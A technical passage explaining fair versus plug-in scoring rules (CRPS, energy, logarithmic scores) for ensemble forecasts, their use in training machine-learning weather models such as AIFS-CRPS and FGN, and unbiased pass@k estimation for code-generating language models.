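For larger sets, the best spread is close to $1 - 2/m$, and the improvement in score shrinks roughly as $1/m^2$. By 50 members the effect is too small to worry most people. Sets of 8 or 12 are convenient for training because each member requires a full run of the model, but at those sizes a generator can lose a fifth or a seventh of its spread, respectively, to improve its score by about 1% or less. The damage is severe with two members, where the generator with the best plug-in score would do 13% worse than one with the correct spread if both produced very large sets.

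The numbers depend on the normal curve, but the plug-in score rewards some narrowing for any continuous distribution. A generator that matches the distribution is already at the optimum under the fair score, so pulling each of its outputs very slightly towards a fixed centre barely worsens that score. The plug-in score differs only by an extra penalty proportional to spread. The pull reduces this penalty in proportion to the size of the pull, which outweighs the loss in the fair score when the pull is small enough.

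### Several quantities at once

Scoring each quantity separately with the CRPS misses errors in how they vary together. Suppose the temperatures in two neighbouring towns are either both one degree above normal or both one degree below, with equal probability. A generator that draws each town's temperature independently from the correct distribution has an average CRPS of 0.5 for each town, the same as a perfect forecast. Yet half of its outputs have one town warm and the other cold, which never happens.

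The energy score closes this gap by putting the ordinary straight-line distance between vectors in place of the absolute difference:

$$\text{ES}(F, \mathbf{y}) = \mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbf{X} - \mathbf{y} \rVert - \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbf{X} - \mathbf{X}' \rVert.$$

In the example, the perfect forecast averages 0.71 and the independent one 0.85. The plug-in version again divides the sum over pairs by $2m^2$, and the fair version divides it by $2m(m-1)$. scoringrules gives the same correction for a wider family called kernel scores, which replace distance with other measures of dissimilarity. The family includes the variogram score, which tests whether the differences between quantities are the right size.

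Adding quantities does not change the amount of spread lost. If the outcome is a normal vector and the generator may only widen or narrow a copy of its distribution, both distances in the energy score grow with $s$ exactly as they did for a single quantity, apart from a common factor. The best spread in the table therefore holds for two towns or two thousand. (The coverage column does not carry over, since it refers to one quantity.)

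### The logarithmic score, where the error runs the other way

The plug-in logarithmic score for a normal curve fitted to the members is

$$\tfrac12 \log(2\pi\hat\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\hat\mu)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2},$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the set. The trouble comes mostly from dividing by $\hat\sigma^2$, which is sometimes very small by chance. Siegert and colleagues worked out the average over independent normal members:

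$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(y-\hat\mu)^2}{\hat\sigma^2}\right] = \frac{m-1}{m-3} \cdot \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{m-1}{m(m-3)}.$$

With five members, the plug-in logarithmic score gives the squared error twice the weight it should, so a generator scores better if it spreads its members too widely. The spread that minimises the expected score is $\sqrt{(m-1)/(m-3)}$ times the true spread, which is 1.41 times for five members, 1.13 for ten and 1.02 for fifty. Tuning the same eight-member generator would produce a spread of 0.79 times the true spread with the plug-in CRPS and 1.18 times with the plug-in logarithmic score.

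The corrected score multiplies the squared-error term by $(m-3)/(m-1)$ and then subtracts a constant that depends only on $m$:

$$\tfrac12 \left[ \psi\!\left(\tfrac{m-1}{2}\right) - \log\!\left(\tfrac{m-1}{2}\right) + \tfrac1m \right].$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function (the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function), which standard scientific software provides. The constant matters when sets differ in size. For generators with the same $m$, the multiplication alone corrects the incentive.

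In their test on European summers, where the plug-in score misranked the System4 forecasts, Siegert and colleagues drew random subsets of the available members, a thousand for each size. The plug-in score improved steadily with size for both System4 and the forecast made of past summers. At the smallest sizes, the past summers scored better even with equal numbers of members, perhaps because System4 ran about 0.3 degrees too cold. The corrected score hardly changed with size, apart from a slight trend among the smallest subsets. It also ranked the original System4 forecasts above the deliberately shifted ones at every size. That result is more convincing than its ranking of System4 above the past summers, because the correct order was known in advance, whereas the order of System4 and the past summers depends on the unknown true distribution of European summers.

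The correction is exact only if the members are normally distributed. Siegert and colleagues tested it on simulated forecasts with heavy tails, skew and two peaks. Some bias remained, partly because a normal curve is the wrong shape for such data however many members there are. The remaining bias was always considerably smaller than that of the plug-in score.

*Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score for forecasts issued as multivariate normal distributions* (Leutbecher and Baran, 2024) extends the correction to $p$ quantities at once. The factor becomes $(m-p-2)/(m-1)$, so the set needs at least $p+3$ members. For a generator that matches the truth, the excess of the plug-in score is roughly $p(p+3)/(4m)$ in larger sets, so keeping the excess constant requires the number of members $m$ to grow with the square of $p$.

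A test of the formula used ECMWF forecasts for autumn 2023, with 8 to 100 members. Each forecast consisted of twelve wind components at six heights. By the plug-in score, a forecast 15 days ahead with 100 members beat a forecast two days ahead with 24, which is absurd as a measure of the weather model's skill. Two days ahead, the plug-in scores of 16 and 100 members differed by 69, and the corrected scores by 0.2. Five days ahead, the differences were 55 and 0.7. The members were often far from normally distributed at these ranges, so the correction seems to tolerate large departures from normality.

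In another example from their paper, two quantities have a true correlation of 0.9, and the generator has the right mean and spread for each but can vary the correlation. With 6 or 12 members, the plug-in score is best when the correlation is too weak, while the corrected score is best at the true correlation with only 6. This happens because the plug-in score again rewards breadth, and with each quantity's own spread fixed, weakening the correlation is the only way to spread the members out.

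### Adjusting to another number of members

The Brier score's adjustment from $m$ members to another number $M$ has a counterpart for the CRPS, which Ferro and colleagues give as

$$\text{plug-in CRPS} - \frac{M-m}{2Mm}\, \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the average distance between distinct members. An unlimited $M$ again gives the fair score. For tuning, a finite $M$ changes which row of the table applies. A generator with 8 members, scored as if it had 50, does best with a spread of 0.96.

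The estimate requires exchangeable members, meaning that relabelling them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws and equally correlated members both meet this requirement. However, the members must be independent for the incentive to be right, as with the fair Brier score.

A stronger assumption allows an estimate even from a single member. If the outcome is itself exchangeable with the members, so that the forecast is already perfect in this sense, the plug-in score only needs multiplying by

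$$\frac{m(M+1)}{M(m+1)}.$$

A single run with an average error of 2 degrees would then imply a CRPS of 1 degree with unlimited members. This formula can't correct an incentive because it multiplies every score by the same number, so the too-narrow generator still ranks first. It also assumes that the fault a developer would want to detect is absent.

The main practical use is saving computing time. Leutbecher and Baran credit Leutbecher's 2019 paper, *Ensemble size: How suboptimal is less than infinity?*, with showing how to estimate differences between large ensembles from experiments on small ones. *Predictive verification for the design of partially exchangeable multi-model ensembles* (2019) measured how much less certain such estimates are. In the computing time needed for 50 forecasts on an 18 km grid, ECMWF could instead run various combinations of 18 km and 29 km forecasts, for example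 40 of each. The paper compared four such combinations with the ensemble of 50 18 km forecasts, using temperatures across the northern hemisphere in summer 2016.

With every member included, 85% of the score differences were statistically significant. The share fell to 83% with eight members per resolution, 78% with four and 57% with two. The eight-member estimates took about a tenth of the computing time and had a correlation of 0.99 with the full results. Saving the same amount of computing time by testing on fewer days ranked the alternatives less reliably. Eight members were therefore nearly as good as the full set here, but two were much worse, even though the adjusted score is unbiased in both cases.

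When the method mixes fine and coarse forecasts, it assumes that any fine member is, on average, equally far from every coarse member. If each coarse member shares its starting conditions with one fine member, those pairs lie closer together and the estimate is wrong.

### What each correction needs

The fair CRPS makes the weakest assumption about the forecast distribution, which can have any shape with a finite mean. It is somewhat noisier than the plug-in score. For two honest members and a normal outcome, its variance from one occasion to the next is about 13% higher, and the difference fades as the set grows. Correcting the logarithmic score, by contrast, shrinks the squared-error term and therefore its fluctuations. Siegert and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, this correction never increases the variance due to the draw of members.

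| Correction | Assumptions | Smallest set | Cost in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair CRPS and energy score | Independent members, any shape with a finite mean | 2 | About 13% above the plug-in CRPS for honest normal pairs, fading with size |
| CRPS adjusted to $M$ members (Ferro and colleagues) | Exchangeable members | 2, or 1 if the forecast is perfect | Significant differences fell from 85% to 83%, 78% and 57% with 8, 4 and 2 members per resolution |
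| Corrected logarithmic score (Siegert and colleagues) | Independent normal members | 4 | None, to a first approximation |
| Multivariate logarithmic score (Leutbecher and Baran) | Independent, jointly normal members | $p+3$ for $p$ quantities | No measured figure; the correction shrinks the squared-error term |

The fair CRPS or energy score is the safer default for tuning a generator, because samples from a complicated model are rarely guaranteed to be normally distributed. The logarithmic scores have an advantage when correlations between quantities matter and a normal distribution is an acceptable approximation.

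One can also compare a 51-member system with a 10-member one without a formula, by drawing many random sets of ten members from the larger system and averaging their plug-in scores. Siegert and colleagues point out that this takes more computing and can't be used to predict what the smaller system would score with more members. It also keeps the incentive of a ten-member plug-in score, so it is useful for comparing systems but not for tuning them.

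### When to leave the score alone

The score needs no correction when the finite set is the product. If a service always issues eight members and its customers treat those eight values as the whole forecast, the plug-in CRPS measures what they receive. For them, a generator with 0.79 of the true spread is about 1% better than one with the true spread. The score also needs no correction when the product is a normal curve fitted to a fixed number of members, though in that case a generator with too much spread gives the better curve.

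Siegert and colleagues warn that once a generator is tuned in this way, its members no longer behave like possible futures, and users should look only at the forecast derived from them. A water authority that feeds each member into its own river model needs members that resemble real weather, so a generator tuned with a corrected score would serve it better. Tuning with the uncorrected score also has to be redone whenever the number of members changes, because the best spread changes too, for example from 0.79 with eight members to 0.85 with twelve.

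The plug-in score is also right for members that a forecaster chooses deliberately. The best choices follow from the sorted form of the CRPS in scoringrules. Ten members get the best plug-in score on average when they sit at the 5th, 15th and so on up to the 95th percentile of the forecaster's belief, which is a sensible summary. They get the best fair score on average when the lowest is at the bottom of the distribution and the highest is at the top. The fair score is meant for random draws, so a forecaster can exploit it by choosing the members.

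### Plug-in and fair scores in recent papers

Papers from 2026 use both versions. *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* reports the fair forms of the CRPS and energy score, and an average CRPS improvement of 7.4% over ECMWF's ensemble. The choice of version can change the CRPS by a similar amount. For a generator that matches the truth, the average plug-in CRPS is $1 + 1/m$ times the fair one, so it is 2% higher with 50 members, 4% with 25 and 10% with 10.

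*LLM as Forecasting Planner* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also uses the unbiased form. In its method, a language model reads a text about, say, a coming heat wave and steers a numerical forecasting model towards futures that fit the text. Each forecast is scored on 25 sampled trajectories. In one baseline, however, these are the 25 that the language model rated highest in a larger pool. They are not independent draws, so the case for calling the estimate unbiased is weaker there.

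Their benchmark score also adds a penalty for trajectories that break a stated limit, such as a maximum value. The penalty is an unbiased CRPS in which each member is ten times the size of a trajectory's violation and the outcome is zero. By the rule of pairs, a violation in only one of the 25 trajectories adds nothing to the score. The plug-in version would add only 1/625 of the tenfold violation, so the penalty is small mainly because of the CRPS itself.

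Some papers, such as *LLM Flow Processes for Text-Conditioned Regression* (Biggs and Willis, 2026), report the CRPS without naming the estimator. On measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, that paper's method scores 0.56 and the next best scores 0.62. This gap would probably remain under either estimator unless the sample sets were small. Even a formula's name may not identify the estimator. According to scoringrules, one well-known sorted form, as published in 2016, was already the fair CRPS. The package multiplies that form's spread term by $(m-1)/m$ to make it agree with the plug-in versions.

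*TEMPER* (Vercellino, 2026) trains a forecasting system on the plug-in CRPS. The system forecasts a time series with 80 decision trees, each of which outputs one possible future, and smooths their outputs into a distribution. Its 90% intervals were far too narrow, containing only 69% of outcomes. The plug-in score's bias is too small to explain this. With 80 independent members, the score is best when the spread is 0.975 times the true spread, which would still give 89% coverage, whereas in a separate check on later forecasts Vercellino had to double the width of the intervals to raise coverage from 54% to 92%. The trees are also fixed functions once trained, so their outputs are closer to a chosen list of values than to independent draws, and the plug-in score is the right one for such a list. A smaller version with 30 shallower trees had better coverage than the full model on the same forecasts,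 83% against 65%, although the plug-in bias on its own would have made its intervals narrower.

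## Weather models trained on fair scores

ECMWF and Google DeepMind have trained global weather models on sets of two forecasts, using fair or nearly fair scores. Sets of two need the least computation, which matters when each member is a forecast of the whole atmosphere. The plug-in CRPS does the most harm at this size, because a generator gets its best score with only 0.38 of the true spread.

### Squared error and blurred weather

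Most of the first machine-learning weather models issued a single forecast and learned by minimising its squared error. Suppose a storm with winds of 20 metres per second will hit one of two towns, with equal probability, and the other will stay calm. A forecast that puts the storm in one town is perfect half of the time. The other half, it is wrong by 20 in both towns and its total squared error is 800, so the average is 400. Forecasting 10 in both towns always gives a squared error of 100 per town, or 200 in total. Squared error therefore favours forecasting a moderate wind in both towns, even though that never happens. A storm forecast for the wrong town counts twice, once as a miss and once as a false alarm, which meteorologists call the double penalty.

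*AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) shows this blurring in ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). When the model is trained on squared error, its wind maps lose small-scale detail between day 1 and day 10 of the forecast. Running several such models as an ensemble doesn't help much, and the ensemble tends to have too little spread.

The CRPS reverses the ranking of the storm forecasts. A generator that puts the storm in each town half the time averages 5 per town, while the moderate-wind forecast scores 10.

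### How AIFS-CRPS learns

AIFS-CRPS is a version of AIFS that produces ensembles. Each training step starts from a past state of the atmosphere, taken from ECMWF's reconstruction of historical weather. The training program runs two or four copies of one network from this state, each with its own random numbers. A small additional network transforms these numbers, and the result adjusts the signals inside the main network, so different numbers lead to different forecasts for six hours later. The program scores the set of forecasts against the weather that followed, computing one CRPS for each variable at each grid point. It then changes the shared parameters to lower a weighted average of these scores.

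Each starting state occurs only once in the record, so nobody can observe the true distribution of the weather that could have followed it. Training doesn't require that distribution, because a fair score works on average over many dates and the network uses the same parameters for all of them.

The network can ignore its random numbers, but doing so worsens its average score. If the outcome has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, identical members at its centre score 0.80 on average, while members with the correct spread score 0.56 (lower is better).

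Under the rule of pairs, a training step moves neither of two members if they straddle the outcome. If both lie on the same side, it pushes only the nearer one towards the outcome. A network with too little spread often puts both members on the same side, and pushing the nearer one then usually drives them apart. A network with too much spread sometimes puts both members far out on the same side, and the large penalty for this reduces the spread. The two effects balance when the spread is right.

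After about 300,000 of these six-hour steps, the program starts feeding the network's output back in as input, eventually extending forecasts to as long as 72 hours. Lang and colleagues trained a coarse version, with grid points about 110 km apart, on four members. For the finer version, at about 30 km, they used two members to limit computation. Training still took about a week on 128 graphics processors. The finished model can produce any number of members, because each one needs only new random numbers.

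### The almost fair CRPS

The fair CRPS has a weakness as a training loss. In the extreme case of the lone dissenter problem, all members but one equal the outcome exactly, and the score is zero however far away the remaining member is. Lang and colleagues worried about this case because developers train large networks with low-precision numbers, often 16 bits or fewer, and rounding to so few bits makes exact agreement with the outcome more likely.

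Their remedy is the almost fair CRPS, a mixture of the two versions:

$$\text{afCRPS} = \alpha \cdot \text{fair CRPS} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{plug-in CRPS}, \qquad \alpha = 0.95.$$

The stray member, at a distance $d$ from the outcome, now adds $(1-\alpha)d/m^2$ to the score. With two members this is $0.0125\,d$, so a stray member 40 degrees off adds half a degree. The penalty is small, but minimizing it always moves the stray member back towards the outcome.

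The price is a slight bias towards narrow forecasts. The fair part pays for spread in full and the plug-in part pays $(m-1)/m$ of the proper amount, so the mixture pays

$$c = 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{m} = 1 - \frac{0.05}{m}.$$

That is 0.975 with two members and 0.9875 with four. For normal forecasts, the best spread $\sqrt{c^2/(2-c^2)}$ is then 0.95 of the true spread with two members and 0.98 with four. A nominal 90% interval would contain 88% of outcomes with two members and 89% with four.

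The almost fair CRPS of $m$ members gives the spread between them a weight of $1 - 0.05/m$, the same as the plug-in CRPS of $20m$ members. It is therefore identical to Ferro and colleagues' adjusted score with $M = 20m$, and training on two members gives the network the same incentive as training on the plug-in score of 40 members. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.99 would raise the best spread with two members to 0.99, but would weaken the pull on a stray member fivefold. It is unclear whether the safeguard is necessary, since Google DeepMind has trained a successful model on the fair CRPS alone.

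### Skill and spread against the physics-based ensemble

Lang and colleagues compared 50 members of AIFS-CRPS with the 50 members of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which runs on a much finer 9 km grid. Both started from the same slightly varied initial states, between February and September 2024. AIFS-CRPS was better for most upper-air variables, typically by 5–20%. It could be worse at and above the 100 hPa pressure level (roughly 16 km up), where the training loss gave errors little weight. The finer-resolution version of AIFS-CRPS also beat the physics-based ensemble for most surface variables. Its rainfall forecasts were better for about the first eight days and worse towards the end of the 15-day range, probably because the members varied too little.

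The individual ensemble members stay sharp, with no visible blurring after ten days. In early versions, small-scale variability grew as the forecast went on, and smooth pressure patterns became wiggly. The network predicts changes to the previous state, so small errors in erasing old features can build up. The developers reduced the problem by removing fine detail from the previous state before adding the predicted change.

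Outside the tropics, the spread of AIFS-CRPS was too large for a range of variables, although the almost fair score alone would be expected to make it 2–5% too small. It also matched the size of the errors less well than the physics-based ensemble's spread did. Lang and colleagues suspect that the initial states are the cause. ECMWF varies them partly to give the physics-based ensemble enough spread, and AIFS-CRPS makes smaller errors, so it needs less. Uncertainty about the initial state may also be counted twice. All members started from the same state during training, so the random numbers had to account for this uncertainty, and the varied initial states then added it again. In first tests, smaller initial variations improved the match between spread and error. A fair loss controls the spread only under training conditions, and here a change in those conditions affected the spread more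 than the 5% of plug-in score in the mixture did.

In eight-member forecasts from 260 starting dates, the network beat the physics-based system on many variables for several weeks, although its training range was only three days. Part of this advantage came from smaller systematic errors. With systematic errors removed, the lead lasted two to three weeks.

### Later models

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, a Google DeepMind model trained on the fair CRPS of two members, with no plug-in part. FGN consists of four separately trained networks, each of which turns random numbers into varied forecasts. The random numbers represent the unpredictability of the weather, and differences between the networks represent uncertainty about the model itself.

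In tests on 2023 weather, FGN and GenCast each produced 56-member ensembles, and FGN had a better CRPS on 99.9% of the combinations of variable, height and forecast range, by 6.5% on average. GenCast is Google DeepMind's earlier diffusion model, which builds each forecast by removing noise in many steps. FGN needs one pass through the network per forecast step and runs about eight times faster. Each FGN network has roughly three times as many parameters as GenCast, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. However, a single smaller network that Alet and colleagues tested also beat GenCast on almost all combinations.

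FGN's spread is more direct evidence for the correction, because it was close to the size of the errors at all forecast ranges. Some of that spread comes from disagreement between the four networks, but a plug-in loss on two members would have rewarded each network for keeping only about two fifths of the spread it needed.

FGN's three-day forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks were about as accurate as GenCast's two-day forecasts. Google DeepMind has since released a specialised cyclone model, described in *Nature* in 2026. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) announces that this model can give an extra day of warning. The model extends FGN to predict the global weather together with the track, intensity and size of cyclones, so its loss for the weather fields is probably a fair CRPS. The developers may have scored the cyclone quantities differently, since these are a different kind of output.

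Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) trained NVIDIA's *FourCastNet 3* with 16-member ensembles, using 1,024 graphics processors for the first stage. The loss combines a CRPS at each grid point with a second term that scores the pattern at each wavelength. At this ensemble size, the choice between the fair and plug-in CRPS matters less, although forecasts would still get the best plug-in score with only 0.89 of the true spread. The model beat the physics-based ensemble and nearly matched GenCast. With 50 members, its forecasts had slightly too much spread on the first day, then too little, and gradually approached the right amount.

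WeatherCraft is tuned on a fair score late in training, in a stage like the post-training of language models. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens*, first used the logarithmic score to train it to predict the weather as a sequence of discrete tokens. They then tuned it on the fair CRPS of two-member ensembles, starting with forecasts one day ahead and moving to two days ahead. In tests with eight members, the fair CRPS (lower is better) changed as follows.

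| Days ahead | Before tuning | After tuning | GenCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0602 | 0.0584 | 0.0510 |
| 5 | 0.1526 | 0.1441 | 0.1347 |
| 10 | 0.2252 | 0.2181 | 0.2126 |
| 15 | 0.2476 | 0.2421 | 0.2400 |

The improvement was 5.6% at day 5 and 2.2% at day 15. At day 15, WeatherCraft came within 1% of GenCast while running 18 times faster. Because the starting point was the same model, this is a cleaner test of fair-score training than comparing different systems. It doesn't show how much a plug-in loss would have improved the results.

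Tokens make the training step harder because a slight change to the parameters either leaves a sampled token as it was or replaces it with another, so the score doesn't change smoothly. Li and colleagues used real sampled tokens to make the forecasts, but calculated the gradient as if each choice were a smooth blend of the options. The resulting gradient is biased, but evidently good enough to lower the score.

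They also used GRPO to train separate versions for particular tasks, such as predicting temperature extremes that last at least three days. Each forecast's reward depended on its own hits, misses and false alarms. The average score for land extremes rose by 0.0055, on a scale from 0 to 1. By Korbak and colleagues' argument, this training favours always issuing the forecast with the highest expected reward, and nothing in the reward favours spread. A penalty for moving away from the original model is the main thing counteracting this loss of spread.

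### What separate scores leave unchecked

All these models compute a CRPS for each variable at each place and average the results. As in the earlier example of two neighbouring towns, a perfect forecast therefore gets the same expected loss as one that draws each place's weather independently from the right distribution.

*A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel, 2025) demonstrates the same gap with sine waves. The simulated outcome is a randomly positioned wave of one wavelength, and the forecasts are eight randomly positioned waves of another. At any single point, the value has the same distribution whatever the wavelength, so the fair CRPS at each point cannot distinguish the right wavelength from a wrong one.

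FGN forecasts combined quantities well, even though its loss scores each variable and place separately. Its CRPS was 8.7% better than GenCast's for regional averages and 4.8% better for wind speed, which combines two predicted wind components. Alet and colleagues think this is because of how randomness enters the network. At each step, a single list of 32 random numbers determines all the variation in 87 million output values, and the network processes it the same way everywhere on the globe. With so few random numbers, the network cannot draw each place's weather independently, so the easiest way to get every place right is probably to learn how places vary together. AIFS-CRPS, in contrast, uses separate random numbers at each point of its internal grid.

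This account is plausible, but it is not a guarantee. Some FGN maps contain faint honeycomb patterns that follow the network's internal mesh. Alet and colleagues suggest that 32 numbers may be slightly too few and may force false correlations between neighbouring places. The loss does little to correct such a fault as long as each point has the right distribution.

A developer can also add the missing check to the loss. Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel split each field into a smoothed version and the remaining detail, and compute the almost fair CRPS for each part. In the sine-wave test, a three-part version of this loss gave its best score at the correct wavelength. When they trained AIFS-CRPS with two parts, the usual skill scores hardly changed, but the maps lost much of their false small-scale variability, though some remained at the smallest scales. FourCastNet 3's wavelength term serves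 the same purpose, and Bonev and colleagues report realistic patterns at all scales even in forecasts 60 days ahead.

The energy score is strictly proper for all quantities jointly, which makes it seem the more principled solution, but Landry, Gouttevin and colleagues (2026), in *STIPP*, doubt that it would work for a complete weather forecast. A single distance across millions of values might barely respond to errors in how those values vary together, and a few members give little information about such a large distribution. For hourly forecasts at 122 stations in the French Alps, their main loss is instead a fair energy score over the 42 hours of each forecast, computed separately for each station and variable. It can detect unrealistic jumps in temperature from hour to hour, but it doesn't compare one station with another.

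Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, provide evidence for this doubt. They trained a diffusion model to forecast weekly sea level at eight stations on the US East Coast, 2 to 12 weeks ahead, and compared 500 ensemble members with 500 draws from past years. At every forecast range, the model had a better CRPS than the past years but a worse variogram score, which is based on differences between stations. They then shuffled the members separately at each station, which removes the relation between stations but leaves each station's forecast unchanged. The energy score barely changed, while the variogram score changed substantially.

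The model in this experiment was trained on all eight stations jointly, so a joint training objective does not guarantee a good joint forecast. More data may not help either. In a simplified model of the atmosphere, the gap between the two kinds of skill persisted when Howard and Barnes increased the training data from the equivalent of 0.7 years to 170 years. Those networks were small, and the result need not hold for systems like FGN. Still, a good CRPS, or even a good energy score, is weak evidence that a model predicts combinations correctly, so developers need to check the combinations that users depend on, such as rainfall over a whole river basin.

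### When members influence one another

The fair CRPS is fair only if the members are independent draws, given the starting state. AIFS-CRPS meets this condition in training because each copy of the network receives only its own random numbers. Many methods for correcting finished forecasts do not meet it, because they adjust each member using the others, for instance through the ensemble mean. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, by Christopher Roberts of ECMWF, shows that such methods can improve the fair CRPS by making the forecast worse.

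His simplest example starts with a perfect ensemble. On each occasion there is a predictable signal $s$. The members are $x_k = s + n_k$ and the outcome is $y = s + e$, where $s$, the $n_k$ and $e$ are independent normal variables with variance 1. The members and the outcome come from the same distribution, so there is nothing to correct. A calibration method now adjusts each member by

$$\hat{x}_k = b\,\bar{x} + c\,(x_k - \bar{x}),$$

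where $\bar{x}$ is the ensemble mean. The number $b$ scales the mean and $c$ scales the spread around it, and $b = c = 1$ changes nothing. If $v$ is the average squared error of the adjusted mean, the expected fair CRPS is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \left( \sqrt{v + \frac{m-1}{m}\,c^2} - \frac{c}{\sqrt{2}} \right).$$

If members were drawn independently with standard deviation $c$ around a fixed centre, the term under the root would be $c^2$, without the factor $(m-1)/m$. That factor appears because deviations from a shared mean always add up to zero. When one member is above the mean, the others must on average be below it, so members lie further apart than independent draws with the same individual variance. The score rewards this extra distance as if it were genuine spread.

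The table shows the results of choosing $b$ and $c$ to minimise the expected fair CRPS. The last column gives the results for the same settings with an unlimited number of members, which show the quality of the underlying forecast.

| Members used for tuning | Fair CRPS at that size | Spread relative to error of the mean | CRPS with unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.564 | 1.00 | 0.564 |
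| 3 | 0.446 | 2.45 | 0.725 |
| 10 | 0.556 | 1.24 | 0.573 |
| 50 | 0.564 | 1.04 | 0.565 |

With three members, the score appears to improve by 21%, but the forecast becomes 29% worse. With two members, there is no best setting. The score keeps falling towards zero as $c$ grows, because the method pushes one member far above the outcome and the other far below.

The plug-in CRPS is not fair here either, but it does less harm because it rewards spread too little, which offsets the extra distance between the members. Tuning with it on three members keeps the spread consistent with the errors but shrinks the ensemble mean too far towards the long-run average. The variance of the forecasts is then 31% lower than that of the outcomes, and the CRPS with unlimited members is about 3% worse than with no adjustment. The correction that makes the score fair for independent members therefore gives worse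 results when members are coupled in this way. Roberts found that the problem grows when the weather is less predictable, as it is several weeks ahead.

Alet and colleagues trained FGN on the fair CRPS but reported plug-in scores because its members have a milder form of dependence. Each of FGN's four networks supplies exactly 14 of the 56 members, so two members picked at random come from the same network 23.6% of the time, compared with 25% for independent draws. Forecasts from different networks tend to differ more than forecasts from the same one, so the fair CRPS would slightly over-reward spread. This did not affect training because they trained each network separately.

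Roberts then tested a neural network that corrects ECMWF's forecasts of weekly temperature up to six weeks ahead. The network uses attention, a mechanism that updates each item with a weighted mixture of information from the others. In the existing design, the items are the ensemble members, and each member's update depends on how the others differ from the ensemble mean. Roberts trained this design to minimize the fair CRPS on forecasts from 1959 to 2017, once with nine members and once with three.

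On forecasts from 2021 to 2023, the version trained on nine members scored slightly better than a design without this coupling, but its spread was about 20% larger than its errors. With three members, the score was much better still, but the spread was 2.8 times the errors, and both were about ten times as large as in the original forecasts. Testing on new dates did not reveal the fault, because the coupling artificially improves the score there too.

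The problem did become apparent when Roberts applied the network trained on nine members to ensembles of 100, after removing each system's average bias. When scored with nine members, the corrected forecasts had seemed clearly better than the originals in weeks two to six. With 100 members, they appeared worse, although this test covered only 24 starting dates.

His solution applies attention across time within each member. A member's forecast for week three can draw on its own forecast for week two, but not on any other member's forecasts. The members therefore remain independent, and the fair CRPS works as intended. Networks trained on three and nine members gave nearly the same results, the spread matched the errors, and the improvement over the original forecasts was similar with nine and 100 members. However, no member can use information about the whole ensemble, so the network has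 to learn indirectly how to correct the spread. Most of the gain came from removing average biases. With those biases removed from the comparison, the first-week forecasts were slightly worse than the originals.

Some applications may need outputs that depend on each other, as when a language model writes several answers together so that each can differ from the last. Training with very large ensembles helps when the coupling fades as members are added, as it does with a shared mean, but some forms of coupling persist at any size. Developers could also add a direct penalty for a mismatch between spread and error. A fair score designed for the particular coupling would be a more complete remedy, but fair scores do not exist for every form of dependence, and when they exist is still an open problem.

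## Pass@k as a measure of repeated attempts

A programmer who needs one working function can ask a language model for many versions, run the tests on each and keep any version that passes. Pass@k measures how often this works. It is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k,$$

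and a benchmark's score is the average over its problems. Higher is better, unlike the penalties in the earlier sections.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used pass@k to test Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, on 164 Python problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. Such gains depend on having a checker to identify a correct attempt. A version with extra training solved 77.5% when the tests could pick a correct attempt from 100, but only 44.5% when the attempt with the highest average log-probability was chosen instead.

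### An unbiased estimate

The simplest method draws $k$ attempts and records whether any of them passed. This is unbiased but noisy, because each problem yields only a 0 or a 1. Chen and colleagues instead drew $n = 200$ attempts per problem, for $k$ up to 100, counted the $c$ correct ones and calculated

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all sets of $k$ attempts from the $n$ that contain only failures. Because the attempts are independent, any given set contains only failures with probability $(1-p)^k$. The expected share is therefore also $(1-p)^k$, even though the sets overlap.

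Substituting the observed success rate $c/n$ for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^k$ can count one failed attempt several times as if it were new evidence, because $(1-c/n)^k$ is the probability of drawing $k$ failures from the $n$ attempts with replacement. The plug-in CRPS has a similar fault, since it compares members with themselves. The table shows the effect for ten attempts at a problem with $p = 0.1$, where the true pass@5 is 0.41.

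| Correct out of 10 | How often this happens | Plug-in pass@5 | Unbiased pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 4 or more | 1% | 0.92 or more | 0.98 or more |
| Average | | 0.35 | 0.41 |

With 50 attempts, the plug-in average rises to 0.40, so the same model appears better only because it made more attempts. In tests by Chen and colleagues, some of the gap remained even when $n$ was more than five times $k$.

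The formula also requires $n$ to count independent attempts. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, warn against setting $n$ to the number of unit tests for a single program. A program that passes 4 of 10 tests would then get a "pass@5" of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 would get 1.000, although neither program works.

### What pass@k rewards when the model is unsure

An unbiased estimate of pass@k still need not give the model the right incentive. A proper scoring rule, as *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) puts it, "encourages You to be honest". To test pass@k for this, suppose a model meets many questions that it cannot tell apart. Each has two possible answers, and the first is right 70% of the time. If the model gives the first answer in a share $q$ of its samples, its expected pass@k is

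$$1 - 0.7\,(1-q)^k - 0.3\,q^k.$$

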